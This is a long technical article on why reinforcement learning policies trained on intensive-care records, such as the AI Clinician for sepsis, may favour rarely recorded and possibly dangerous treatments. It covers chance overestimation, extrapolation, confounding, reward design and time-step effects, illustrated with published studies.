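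In experiments with a simulated robot, one type of network often overestimated values by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1. A table built from patient counts cannot be that far off, because each of its values is a mixture of recorded outcomes and stays between −100 and +100.

A table can still be badly wrong within its limits, as *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) showed with roulette. The paper explained that the highest of several sample averages overestimates the highest true average, assuming independent samples for each option. It then tested Q-learning on a choice between 170 bets and walking away. Nearly every $1 bet loses about 5 cents on average, while walking away is worth 0. After 100,000 rounds of updating every action, the program valued all the bets at more than $22. A learning rate that declined more slowly reduced this to about $9.60, which would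 still keep the program gambling.

All of these bets received the same number of updates, so none was rare. Taking the maximum can therefore inflate the values of well-recorded actions too, and a preference for rare treatments also requires some estimates to be noisier than others. With unlimited play, van Hasselt's program would eventually have reached the correct values. A program learning from hospital records can process them any number of times, but the outcomes of the same five patients will not change.

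### Are the sickest patients more at risk?

These calculations explain why a program might prefer rare treatments, but not why this would happen mostly with severely ill patients. To isolate the effect of severity, the table compares states in which the rare treatment's survival rate is always 10 percentage points lower than the usual treatment's. The last two columns give the chance that the rare treatment still looks better, assuming the usual treatment's survival rate is known exactly.

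| State | Usual treatment's survival | Rare treatment's true survival | Rare treatment wins with 5 records | Rare treatment wins with 20 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 95% | 85% | 44% | 4% |
| Severe | 40% | 30% | 16% | 11% |
| Nearly hopeless | 15% | 5% | 23% | 2% |

With five records of the rare treatment, the program is most likely to prefer it wrongly in the mild state. All five patients must survive to beat the usual treatment's 95%, and when the true survival rate is 85%, that happens 44% of the time (0.85⁵). With 20 records, the mistake is more likely in the severe state than in the mild one, because 9 survivors out of 20 are enough in the severe state, while all 20 must survive in the mild state, which is unlikely. The order also reverses when the results in the usual treatment's 400 records vary by chance. The probability of the mistake is then 44% in the mild state and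 31% in the severe state with five records, and 10% and 17% with 20.

The contrast between the mild and severe states is greater for a more harmful treatment. If the rare treatment lowered survival by 30 percentage points instead of 10, then with five records it would still look better than the usual treatment about 12% of the time in the mild state, but only about 1% of the time in the severe one.

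Severity affects how noisy the estimates are, because p(1 − p) is largest when half the patients survive. The noise increases as survival falls from 95% to 50%, then decreases as survival falls further. With the same number of patients, a treatment with 5% survival has the same standard error as one with 95%. Noise alone therefore doesn't explain why the problem affects the sickest patients in particular.

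A program can prefer a rarely given treatment in severe states if those states have fewer records per treatment. Suppose that a mild state and a severe state each have eight rare treatments, with 20 records per treatment in the mild state and five in the severe one. At least one rare treatment appears better than the usual treatment 27% of the time in the mild state and 76% of the time in the severe state. With only five records per treatment, the mild state's figure would rise to 99%, so the severe state's higher figure is due to its smaller number of records, not its severity.

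A wrong choice is also more likely when more treatments are in use. If doctors give stable patients either nothing or a little fluid, few alternatives have enough records to meet a minimum such as the AI Clinician's five. For patients in shock, doctors may try many combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and each additional combination is another chance for a lucky result. The chance of a wrong choice is 4% in a mild state with one rare treatment that has 20 records, and 76% in a severe state with eight treatments that have five records each. Severe states plausibly do have fewer records per treatment and more treatments, since extremely ill patients are less common and their care is more varied, but only counts from real records can confirm this.

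A low score for the usual treatment also matters because a rare treatment can then beat it by a larger margin through luck. If a severe illness lowers the survival rate of every treatment equally, a rare treatment has a lower score to beat but is also less likely to produce survivors. However, if every patient who received it happens to survive, it beats the usual treatment by 60 percentage points in the severe state, compared with 5 in the mild state. The error passed back to earlier decisions can therefore be much larger in severe states.

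Many models use regularisation, which keeps them from fitting their data too closely. Bastani and colleagues point out that it pulls estimates towards zero where data are scarce, so a rare treatment's estimate does not depend fully on the patients who received it. In the sepsis studies, zero corresponds to 50% survival. A rare treatment pulled all the way to zero would rank below a usual treatment worth +90 in the mild state, but above one worth −20 in the severe state. This error would favour rare treatments specifically in patients who usually die, even if none of the recorded patients had been lucky.

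## What else can produce the same dangerous recommendation?

If six patients received a rare dose and all six survived, luck is one possible explanation. Another is that doctors gave the dose only to patients they expected to recover.

Besides chance, four causes can lead a program to recommend a dangerous treatment. The program may have no data on the treatment, the patients who received it may have differed from the rest, the reward may measure the wrong thing, or the time steps may be too long. More than one can contribute to the same recommendation.

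### No data on the treatment

A table stores a separate value for each pair of state and action, while a neural network fits one formula to all the patients. The formula gives a value for any action in any patient, even if no doctor ever took that action with someone so ill. That value comes from patterns in other patients, who are often healthier, and any resulting error is called extrapolation error.

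Suppose mildly ill patients have a value of 90 without a vasopressor and 50 with a high dose, so going without appears to add 40 points. Severely ill patients all received the high dose, and their value is −40. If the network has learned a single effect of the drug for everyone, it adds the same 40 points for severely ill patients and estimates their value without the drug at 0. Since 0 is higher than −40, the program recommends no vasopressor. But nearly all of these patients might die without one, which would make the true value of withholding it close to −100.

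A more flexible network could learn that the drug's effect depends on severity, but only from records of severely ill patients who did not receive it. If there are none, nothing in the data can correct the value of 0, and adding records of mildly ill patients would not help. The error can also lead to overtreatment. If stable patients never receive the highest doses, the network may value those doses for them as it does for patients in shock.

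Yan, Shen and colleagues warn in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* that a program can make harmful recommendations when it generalises beyond clinical expertise. They add that restricting the program's actions is not enough, because it does not control which states patients reach later.

Extrapolation probably affected many earlier studies. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues report in *Deep offline reinforcement learning for real-world treatment optimization applications* that the vast majority of studies in this field used methods that perform poorly on fixed records, such as double deep Q-networks. But extrapolation cannot explain the AI Clinician's recommendations, because that system used a table and excluded actions with fewer than five records. It is also less likely in newer work such as *medR*, whose sepsis policies come from batch-constrained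 Q-learning, a method that rules out actions doctors were unlikely to take.

### Patients who differed in ways missing from the state

Confounding by indication can mislead a program even when it has plenty of data. Suppose 1,000 patients are in the same state, but doctors can see at the bedside that half are likely to recover and half gravely ill. Doctors withhold vasopressors from 50 patients, mostly ones who look likely to recover. Withholding the drug lowers survival by 10 percentage points in both groups.

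| Patients | Survival with the usual treatment | Survival with vasopressors withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to recover | 322 of 460 (70%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Gravely ill | 98 of 490 (20%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Everyone in the state | 420 of 950 (44%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |

The program uses only the bottom row, so it recommends withholding the drug, which is worse for every patient. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. With ten times as many patients, the percentages would be the same, so the program would make the same wrong recommendation from a more precise estimate.

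The solution is to record what the doctors saw. Gottesman and colleagues note that choosing a vasopressor dose well requires knowing about a patient's heart disease and what happened in the last 24 hours. A state that merges patients into a few hundred clusters loses much of that information.

Confounding can also make withholding treatment look worse than it is. When doctors stop treating a dying patient, the records show no treatment followed by death. A program that maximises value would then tend to avoid withholding treatment, while one that imitates doctors could copy the withdrawal and apply it to patients who might have lived. Ren and Liao, in an audit listed by the American Medical Informatics Association, examined a Medical Decision Transformer, a model that predicts actions from past records instead of picking the highest Q-value. It lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose,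 although rising lactate is a warning sign of poor blood flow. Copied withdrawal is one possible cause, and the result suggests that undertreatment can occur even in a program that does not pick the highest Q-value.

### The stroke registry study

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) investigates how confounding can create an apparent benefit, using a Korean stroke registry. The registry covers 129,033 patients from 20 hospitals between 2008 and 2023. The main analysis used 44,894 patients from the period after a 2018 guideline update.

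The program chose among six drug strategies for preventing further blood clots, such as two antiplatelet drugs together or an anticoagulant with a statin. It used 421 features of each patient to make one decision in the acute phase and one at discharge. The reward was based mainly on disability three months later, measured on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

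Rhee estimated the learned policy's gain over the doctors with fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict how a fixed policy would perform. In an initial comparison of five families of algorithms, none clearly beat the doctors. In the main analysis, which used conservative Q-learning, there was a small estimated gain of 0.0069. When Rhee added a penalty for patients who got worse within 72 hours, the gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). One point of disability is worth 0.167 on this scale, so the larger gain is about 6% of a point.

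Rhee argues that the gain came from the reward. Disability at three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was at the start, so the reward partly measures severity instead of the effect of treatment. Rhee calls this reward-embedded confounding.

To correct the reward for patients' baseline condition, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability from 743 baseline features that excluded treatment. The new reward was the predicted disability score minus the actual one. Suppose two patients both score 4, but the model predicted 5 for one and 2 for the other. Under the original reward they get the same value. Under the new one, the first patient's reward is positive because they did better than predicted, and the second's is negative because they did worse.

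| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month disability | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Three-month disability, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Three-month disability, corrected | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Three-month disability and early worsening, both corrected | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| One-year disability (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| One-year disability, corrected | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

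After full correction, the three-month gain was about 1.5% of a disability point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The correction may also have removed some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate, but the gain would still be very small with that added back. A separate analysis of 32,583 patients found no significant difference between treatments in how often strokes recurred.

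A standard check, the E-value, did not reveal the problem. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. The E-value for the gain of 0.0101 was 18.37, which would normally suggest a very robust finding. But the E-value does not address severity that enters through the reward. Rhee also calculated it with a non-standard formula that includes the standard error, so a high value partly reflects the precision of the estimate.

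The study gives good reason to distrust the apparent gain, but its explanation is less certain. In an exact calculation, correcting for a prediction made from baseline data would shift every policy's value by the same amount, so the gap between two policies would not change. The gap may have shrunk because the 743 features included information about severity that the program's 421 did not, which would be ordinary confounding by indication. The correction may also have reduced errors in the models that estimate value.

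In addition, the corrected three-month reward dropped a penalty for death and a bonus for very good outcomes, so more than one thing changed. The one-year comparison is more convincing because its final reward has no such difference. The result also depends on the details of the correction. When Rhee corrected the disability score but not the penalty for early worsening, the estimate fell to −0.0065.

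The study shows that a false gain can appear even when no strategy has a very small number of patients overall. The least common of the six strategies went to 1.7% of patients, or about 760 people. Because the study measured average benefit, it does not show that the program recommended anything dangerous.

### A reward that measures the wrong thing

*medR* points out that a reward based only on survival can misjudge care, because a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very ill one may die despite the best treatment. If death is unavoidable in a given state, every treatment scores equally badly and the ranking is unaffected. But if treatment makes a small difference, the program may not detect it.

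Suppose one treatment saves 12% of patients in a severe state and another saves 10%. Each treatment would need nearly 2,000 patients for the 2-point difference to reach twice its standard error. With as few records per treatment as the AI Clinician had, the ranking depends mostly on luck and on which patients received which treatment. A survival-only reward therefore makes chance and confounding more harmful, even if the reward itself is unbiased.

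The experiments in *medR* offer limited support for this concern. On sepsis, a policy trained only on survival matched doctors' actions in surviving patients 25.4% of the time, compared with 27.7% for a policy whose reward tracked changes in the patient's measurements and subtracted a penalty for treatment. Agreement with doctors doesn't prove that a policy is safe. The survival-only policy also had a much lower estimated value (−45.3, compared with −12.4), though it was still above the doctors' −54.5. But *medR* calculated these values with rewards written by a language model, which put a policy trained for survival at a disadvantage unless those rewards tracked survival closely.

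Leaving survival out of the reward creates a different risk. Suppose a program earns one point for every four-hour step in which mean arterial pressure is at least 65. If a moderate vasopressor dose keeps a patient at 63, the program earns nothing. If a very high dose keeps the patient at 70, it earns 18 points over three days, even if the dose deprives the gut of blood. Gottesman and colleagues warn of this kind of overdosing. In *medR*, policies trained on conventional rewards, which don't penalize treatment, tended to recommend higher doses than policies trained on the paper's own reward.

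Small rewards for lowering a drug dose can also encourage too little treatment. *ABC’S of AI* discusses OVISS, a reinforcement learning study of vasopressor treatment that gave −20 for a death and +1 for each reduction in the norepinephrine dose. Twenty reductions would offset the penalty for a death, and according to the article, such small rewards can add up and influence the policy too much.

*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026) compares two policies for setting hourly doses of opioids and three types of sedative, both trained on 47,144 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV. One policy's reward depended only on reported pain. The other's also included a penalty for death up to 30 days after discharge, with ten times the weight of pain. Training discouraged both policies from departing far from doctors' doses.

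The policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses. As the burden of illness rose, the pain-only policy moved towards more opioid and less of the sedative propofol than doctors gave. The policy that included survival did the opposite. The researchers used the same records and algorithm for both policies, so the choice of reward probably caused the difference in what they recommended for the frailest patients.

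The evidence that the pain-only policy would cause more deaths is weaker. In stays held back from training, mortality was higher where doctors' doses were closer to the pain-only policy (a rank correlation of 0.119, on a scale from −1 to 1) and lower where doses were closer to the policy that included survival (−0.316). But the pain-only policy resembled the way doctors treat patients with many illnesses, who are more likely to die anyway. This confounding by indication could produce some or all of the pattern, and the researchers caution that these results are associations.

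The two papers also disagree about whether to count deaths after discharge. In its survival-only comparison, *medR* counted only deaths in intensive care, arguing that a death 60 days after discharge could teach a program that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake. Romero-Hernández and Camara consider later deaths important for safety. Longer follow-up can reveal delayed harm, but it also includes more deaths that intensive-care treatment could not have prevented, so it needs more data.

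### Time steps that are too long

Grouping data into four-hour time steps hides the order of measurements and doses. Suppose a patient's hourly pressure readings are 50, 66, 74 and 74, and doctors start a vasopressor after the first. The average is 66, just above the usual target of 65, so the record shows a patient with adequate pressure receiving a vasopressor, even though the drug is what restored the pressure. If many such patients survive, the program may learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them, as Jeter and colleagues feared.

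Researchers can avoid this by pairing each treatment with measurements from the previous step, but this can cause the opposite error. If the patient's pressure averaged 80 in the previous step, the record shows 80, then a vasopressor, then 66. The drug appears to have lowered the pressure, so the program may learn to withhold it.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, found this reversal in real records of insulin treatment. The processed data reversed the apparent order of cause and effect in over 70% of cases where a glucose measurement and the insulin adjustment that followed it fell within the same time step.

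Long time steps cause confounding because averaging the measurements within each step discards the individual readings that doctors acted on. Schulam and Saria (2018) demonstrated this in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, using a simulation where they knew an action's true effect. When they averaged measurements over 20 or 25 of the simulation's small steps, their model estimated that the action had the opposite effect. The bias disappeared when actions did not depend on earlier measurements, and a model that kept the exact measurement times had no bias.

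To see how much harm this could do, Frost and colleagues simulated a trial with 30 diabetes patients. They trained three algorithms on the same records, with either the original timing or fixed time steps, and then let the learned policies control insulin. Every policy trained on four-hour steps did worse than the policy that had generated the records. One of the algorithms only imitates recorded actions, so the harm did not depend on choosing the highest-scoring action. The simulation spaced decisions at random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates, so the effect in sepsis may be larger or smaller.

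*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 stays from MIMIC-III. It used two versions of the same learning method, which differed in how they estimated the clinicians' policy. Policies learned from one- and two-hour steps were the best and most stable overall with one version, but no step size was consistently best with the other.

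The differences were often small. On test data with four-hour steps, the better version's policies had an estimated survival of 94.9% when learned from one-, two- or four-hour steps and 94.4% when learned from eight-hour steps, compared with 94.1% for the clinicians. These averages across all patients could hide a problem in the sickest patients. Sun and Tang also paired each treatment with earlier measurements, so their study does not test the mix-up between a recovered pressure and the drug that restored it.

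Undertreatment can occur even with short time steps. The AI Clinician that Jeter and colleagues rebuilt used one-hour steps and still recommended withholding treatment from their example patient. Other details of data processing can also matter, such as the early-discharge artefact that Ji and colleagues found.

### Telling the causes apart

By counting how often doctors took an action in a given state, researchers can find missing data and a high risk of chance error. These counts don't expose confounding, a poor reward or a mistaken order of events, because those problems can distort the values of common treatments too. To find them, researchers need to add information about the patients, change the reward or shorten the time steps, and then check whether the recommendation changes.

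| Cause | Would more records cure it? | Does it depend on how often doctors took the action? | Too little or too much treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Yes, if they include the action in that state | Yes, it is worst for rare actions | Either, depending on which action is rare |
| No data | Only if doctors start taking the action in similar patients | Yes, it arises when there are no records | Often too little in severe states, where doctors rarely withhold treatment |
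| Confounding by indication | No, the records need more information about each patient | No, it can affect common actions too | Too little if the treated patients were sicker, too much if they were healthier |
| Survival-only reward | Partly, because small differences become easier to detect | Partly, because rare actions have the noisiest values | Either |
| Reward that omits survival | No | No | Often too much, but too little if lower doses earn a reward |
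| Long time steps | No, the records need more precise timing | No | Too much if a recovered pressure is paired with the drug, too little if the drug appears to lower the pressure |

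## How often do policies learned from real records choose rare treatments?

To measure how often a policy chooses rare treatments, researchers must count how often clinicians made each recommended choice in the same state. Few papers publish these counts. The most detailed are from Ji and colleagues, who rebuilt the AI Clinician on 20,090 admissions from MIMIC-III.

### Six survivors in one state

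Ji and colleagues searched for recommendations that were both rare and much more aggressive than usual care. In 15 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended action at most 1% of the time. The researchers picked one of the ten most extreme, a state that occurred 632 times in the training data. Patients in that state had mostly normal measurements, apart from a slightly raised white blood cell count.

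| | Clinicians' most common action | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid over four hours | 30 ml | 848 ml |
| Vasopressor (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | None | 0.13 |
| Times clinicians chose it | 161 | 6 |
| Patients who survived | 148 | 6 |
| Patients who died | 13 | 0 |

Thirty millilitres is roughly enough to keep an intravenous line open, so the usual choice was close to no treatment. The recommended vasopressor dose alone would give a patient the maximum SOFA score for circulation.

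Survival was 92% with the common treatment and 100% with the rare one, but six patients are too few to show a difference. If both treatments were equally good, all six patients on the rare one would survive with a probability of (148/161)⁶, or about 60%. The exact 95% confidence interval for the rare treatment's survival rate is 54% to 100%. If the true rate were 54%, all six would survive only 2.5% of the time (0.54⁶). The interval for the common treatment is much narrower (about 87% to 96%).

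The rare treatment could therefore be considerably worse than usual care. If its true survival rate were 80%, 12 more of every 100 patients would die than with usual care, yet a group of six patients would still all survive 26% of the time. If the two treatments were equally good, the chance of every patient surviving would not fall below 5% until 36 patients had been treated.

The program could also choose other rare actions. Suppose the state had four of them, each with six records and each exactly as good as usual care. At least one would have only good outcomes by luck 98% of the time.

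All of these figures are calculated as if the outcomes were independent. If some of the six records come from the same patient, the evidence is even weaker.

### How the model used the six records

The survival counts show how little six records can establish, but the program ranked the treatments by Q-value instead. Policy iteration calculates Q-values from the states patients moved to four hours later. The rare dose's Q-value is the average value of the next states its six patients reached, multiplied by the discount factor of 0.99. Those state values depend mostly on other patients who passed through the same states, so a survivor who first moved into a state with a poor outlook would still lower the dose's Q-value.

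This reduces the noise in one respect, because the value of a next state averages over many patients and varies less than one patient's survival or death. But six records can lead to at most six of the model's 752 states, and the model gives each of those states a probability of at least one in six. The next states' values may also depend on later recommendations that rest on equally few records. The 60% figure measures how weak the survival evidence is, not the probability that the model ranked the two treatments wrongly.

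The model's predictions for the woman recovering from heart surgery suggest that it represented the effects of vasopressors poorly. Ji and colleagues used the estimated transitions to simulate five possible courses for her under the recommended policy. Vasopressors raise blood pressure within about half an hour, and hers had risen promptly when she received one soon after the operation. In the simulations, however, her pressure hardly changed in the time step after the dose. In one, she received 0.675 micrograms per kilogram per minute, five times the dose in the table, and her pressure did not rise until about eight hours later.

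Her history suggests another explanation for the six survivors. Surgical patients may need a vasopressor for a few hours after an operation and then recover well, as she did. If some of the six were such patients, their survival would reflect the reason they were in intensive care. The state contained no information about surgery, so it could not distinguish them from other patients.

### The 100 rarest recommendations

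To find out whether this state was exceptional, Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states where the smallest share of clinicians had chosen the recommended action.

| Across the 100 states | Clinicians' most common action | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Average records per state | 154.5 | 6.4 |
| Average share of clinicians' choices | 35.7% | 1.5% |
| States where it includes a vasopressor | 1 | 87 |
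| States where it includes a large vasopressor dose | At most 1 | 49 |

A large dose means one in the upper half of the non-zero doses that clinicians gave. Together, the 100 states account for 26.2% of the transitions in the training data, so for more than a quarter of the recorded four-hour steps, the program would have recommended an action that clinicians very rarely took in that state. The average of 6.4 records is barely above the program's minimum of five, so many of the recommended actions had only just qualified.

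This count is the strongest evidence that a policy learned from real patients favours rare actions. But it concerns overtreatment, mostly of patients whose clinicians saw no need for a vasopressor. Few patients in shock can have been in these states, since most would have received the drug. The count therefore supports the criticism's claim about rare actions but doesn't test its claim about severe illness.

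The ranking method makes severe states hard to find. Because every recommended action had at least five records, an action can have a share of 1.5% only in a state with at least 333 visits. In a state with 50 visits, its share can't be lower than 10%. The 100 states averaged about 430 visits each, roughly twice the average for all 750 states. If the sickest patients are spread over states with few visits, a recommendation based on five or six records there would have too high a share to make the list.

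Ranking by rarity also helps explain why so many recommendations included vasopressors. Of the 25 possible actions, 20 include a vasopressor and 10 include a large dose of one. A program that picked at random from all 25 would recommend a vasopressor in about 80 of 100 states and a large dose in about 40, not far below the 87 and 49 observed. This comparison is approximate because the five-record minimum left fewer actions to choose from, but the counts do not show that the program had detected any benefit from vasopressors.

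### A false link between vasopressors and discharge

Ji and colleagues found that the way the AI Clinician's code handles time may also cause the high doses. The code keeps at most 20 time steps per patient. If a patient is still in intensive care when this window ends, the code adds a final transition to an end state, survival or death, depending on whether the patient was alive at 90 days. In the table of transitions, the patient therefore appears to have left intensive care at that moment.

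The table does not include how long a patient has been in intensive care, so the false departures are spread over the whole stay. Suppose patients visited a state 100 times and the window closed on 10 of those visits. The model then gives every patient who enters that state at least a 10% chance of leaving immediately, even in the first hours of treatment.

To check that the transitions were at fault, and not the recommendations, the researchers simulated patients under the clinicians' own policy. Far too many of the simulated stays ended early, although their lengths should have had about the same range as the real ones. The AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski and colleagues, had missed this in an earlier check because they compared averages. In their reply to Jeter and colleagues, they reported an average length of 14.51 steps in the simulation and 14.42 in the data, with almost identical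 mortality. An excess of very short stays can leave the average unchanged if there are also more long ones.

The false departures can make vasopressors look better than they are. Among survivors whose records ran out, 10.3% were on a vasopressor at the last step, compared with 4.9% of survivors whose stays ended with discharge. Each record that ran out on a vasopressor links that dose directly to the full reward of +100. The discount factor adds to the advantage, because survival ten steps later counts for only about 90. Ending a stay ten steps early therefore adds as much discounted reward as raising survival by almost five percentage points, which is a large difference in a state where 92% of patients survive anyway.

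In simulations of the learned policy, 52.8% of the patients who left intensive care and survived were on a vasopressor when they left, and 31.2% were on a large dose. Clinicians would normally wean a patient off the drug and watch for a relapse before discharge. The four-hour steps may explain some of these cases, because the record keeps the highest dose in each step. A patient who received a vasopressor briefly and was stable by the end of the step appears to have left while on it.

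This makes it hard to tell how much of the overtreatment is due to small samples. The two causes can also reinforce each other. One false departure changes the estimated chance of leaving by 17 percentage points when there are six records, but by less than one point when there are 161. Ji and colleagues write only that high doses "may be linked" to small sample sizes. Retraining the policy without the false departures, and separately with a higher minimum count, would show how many of the 87 vasopressor recommendations remain, but they report no such test.

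### The developers' count

Komorowski and colleagues had published a more reassuring count in 2019. Clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and the researchers concluded that the AI Clinician "does not suggest rare decisions that were nearly never taken".

The two sets of figures are compatible. If 513 states are above 5%, the other 237, or 32%, are at or below it, so the earlier count by itself implies that nearly a third of the recommendations were uncommon choices. That leaves ample room for 100 states with an average of 1.5%. The figures need not match exactly, because Ji and colleagues used a somewhat different group of patients and ran the clustering themselves.

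A 5% threshold is also low. If clinicians divided their choices evenly among 25 actions, each would have a share of 4%. A share above 5% can also come from very few patients. In a state with 110 visits, six records make up 5.5%. The number of records matters more than the share for judging noise, and the reply does not give that number.

The reply's figure is also a share of states, although the reply words it as "over 2/3 of the time". States differ greatly in how many transitions they contain. The 100 states in the later analysis were 13% of all states but held 26% of the transitions, so recommendations that look uncommon when counted by state may affect a larger share of decisions.

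Komorowski and colleagues also defended recommending vasopressors to more patients. They argued that current practice should not be the standard of correctness, since an algorithm may identify treatment patterns that are "new or infrequent". They cited a randomised trial in which early norepinephrine improved the control of septic shock, and noted that most of the recommended doses were low. In *Smart Imitator*, which learns from clinical decisions of uneven quality, two sepsis policies followed clinicians' general pattern but likewise used more vasopressor, and the paper also cites supporting trials.

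This is a reasonable defence of giving the drug earlier to patients whose blood pressure is falling. It is weaker for a patient with mostly normal measurements, because a trial in septic shock provides little evidence about her. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the program avoids rare decisions. If a new treatment pattern is worth considering because it is uncommon, the records contain few patients to judge it by.

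### Do the recommendations survive a change of clusters?

If a recommended action were clearly better than the alternatives, small changes in how researchers define the states should seldom change the recommendation. Gottesman and colleagues tested this in a 2018 paper using records from 19,275 sepsis patients. They sorted the patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a policy, then repeated the procedure four times with different random starting points for the clustering algorithm but the same data and learning method.

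The four new policies agreed with the original on an average of 26% of treatment choices (±5 percentage points). With 200 clusters instead of 100, agreement fell to 14%. Two policies choosing at random among 25 actions would agree 4% of the time, so agreement was higher than chance, but most recommendations still depended on how the clustering happened to turn out.

The result is more worrying because these models had far more data per action than the AI Clinician. Patients averaged 13 time steps each, which gives about 250,000 decisions. With 100 states and 25 actions, that is about 100 records per state-action pair, compared with at most 13 in the AI Clinician. Since clinicians concentrate on a few actions per state, many pairs must have had far fewer. The AI Clinician's developers trained 500 models on different clusterings and kept one. This experiment suggests that many of the other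 499 would have recommended something else for the same patient.

Low agreement does not prove that the policies were choosing rare actions that looked good by chance. Recommendations of two neighbouring fluid levels count as a disagreement even if the difference has no effect on the patient. When several actions are almost equally good, the top one can change without harm. A new clustering also changes which patients share a state, and therefore the amount of confounding. However, the experiment does rule out that most recommendations reflected large, stable differences between treatments.

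### Do treatments leave a visible trace in the data?

Park and colleagues, whose 2024 paper contains the common version of the criticism, asked instead whether knowing a patient's treatment helps to predict how ill the patient will be some hours later. If it does not, a program has little information to tell good doses from bad ones.

The study used 33,779 patients from MIMIC-IV and a database covering many US hospitals, with just over two million hourly time steps. Its models were transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Each predicted how one of three measures of severity would change after 6, 12 or 18 hours: the SOFA score, a score that counts signs of inflammation, or the shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure). One group of models received the patient's state and the later fluid and vasopressor doses, a second received only the state,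 and a third only the doses. Training each combination from three random starting points produced 81 models.

Models trained with the treatment doses predicted about as well as models trained without them. The researchers also gave the trained models false doses, either all zeros or real doses shuffled at random among the test cases. The typical error differed by no more than 0.05 standard deviations across the true, zero and shuffled doses for the inflammation score and the shock index, and by no more than 0.1 for SOFA.

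In a second experiment, Park and colleagues trained models to predict the doses from the state. The models did poorly, especially for fluids and for doses several hours ahead, which is evidence against the explanation that clinicians treat similar patients so similarly that the state already reveals the dose. Clinicians did vary their treatment, but the variation had no measurable effect on later severity. If the doses really differ so little in their effects, most of the differences between estimated Q-values will be noise, and the action with the highest value will often be one with few records.

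However, the models may simply have failed to use the doses, as the researchers acknowledge. The SOFA results give some reason to suspect this. The SOFA score partly reflects the vasopressor dose, so a model given the later doses should have predicted it at least slightly better. The experiment also averages over all patients, so a treatment that matters greatly in a few severe states could have almost no effect on the overall error. The outcome was severity within 18 hours, whereas the AI Clinician learned from survival at 90 days. The result is consistent with noise dominating the comparison of treatments, but the experiment did not measure that noise.

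### Related counts from 2026

Three papers from November 2026 contain related figures, though none of them lists recommendations by number of records as Ji and colleagues did.

The clearest example involves children on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body when the heart or lungs fail. In *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) applied fitted Q-iteration to about 6,000 hours of records from 78 patients. This method uses the Q-learning update but estimates the values with a regression model. Every hour, the program could recommend raising, lowering or not changing each of four machine and ventilator settings. Clinicians mostly left these settings alone.

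The plain version disagreed with clinicians in 68% of test time steps, about the same as the 67% expected from choosing at random among three options. When the researchers let the program depart from usual practice only for options with at least five records in a cluster of similar patients, the rate fell to 20%. Minimums of 10 and 15 records lowered it to 11% and 9%. Most of the disagreement therefore depended on options with fewer than five records, either because the program recommended them or because their values had affected earlier decisions.

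These children were among the most severely ill patients in any hospital, so the study connects rare actions with severe illness more directly than the sepsis counts do. But it does not compare them with healthier patients, and the sample is very small. A recommendation that differs from what clinicians chose is also not necessarily harmful.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* includes a policy that always takes the highest-valued of the 25 actions. On 500 test patients from MIMIC-III, the researchers compared this policy's probability of taking each recorded action with the clinicians' probability. The two differed by more than a factor of 20 in 91.8% of time steps. When the choice was limited to eight suggestions from a model trained to imitate clinicians, the figure was 47–48%.

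The 91.8% mostly measures how often the policy's action differs from the recorded one. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state gives every other action a probability of zero, so any mismatch with the record exceeds the factor of 20. According to the paper, the imitating model spread its choices over the equivalent of about seven actions. If clinicians used seven actions equally often in a state, a policy that always picked one of them would mismatch the record 86% of the time without recommending a rare treatment.

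In the benchmark analysis by Alif and colleagues, by contrast, learned policies seldom chose rare treatments. ICU-Sepsis, the simulated intensive care unit they studied, has 713 states and 25 actions, or 17,825 state-action pairs. Only 2,238 of these pairs, about 13%, have more than 20 records in MIMIC-III, which averages to roughly three actions per state. Three learned policies that were free to choose any action took one with 20 or fewer records in only 0.3% to 3.4% of their decisions, compared with 12.1% for the benchmark's version of the clinicians.

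Learned policies can thus be less inclined than clinicians to choose rare actions, but this test was easy. All three policies came from methods designed to be cautious about unfamiliar actions, not from plain Q-learning. They also learned from 10,000 simulated stays, not directly from hospital records. The simulation discards the recorded outcomes of rare actions and gives each one the average effect of the well-recorded actions in the same state. The six survivors who made an unusual dose look perfect in the rebuilt AI Clinician would therefore have no influence in this simulation.

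## What do learned policies recommend for the sickest patients?

Ji and colleagues counted rare recommendations mostly in stable patients. In several other studies that sort a policy's recommendations by SOFA score, plain deep Q-networks recommend less treatment than clinicians give the sickest patients. But these studies do not report how many records each recommendation was based on, and they cannot show what would have happened to patients if clinicians had followed it.

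### A deep Q-network at high SOFA scores

The first of these comparisons, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017), appeared a year before the AI Clinician. It trained a deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values with a neural network, on 17,898 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. The network chose among the usual 25 dose combinations every four hours. The reward was +15 for survival and −15 for death, with smaller rewards whenever a patient's SOFA score or lactate fell.

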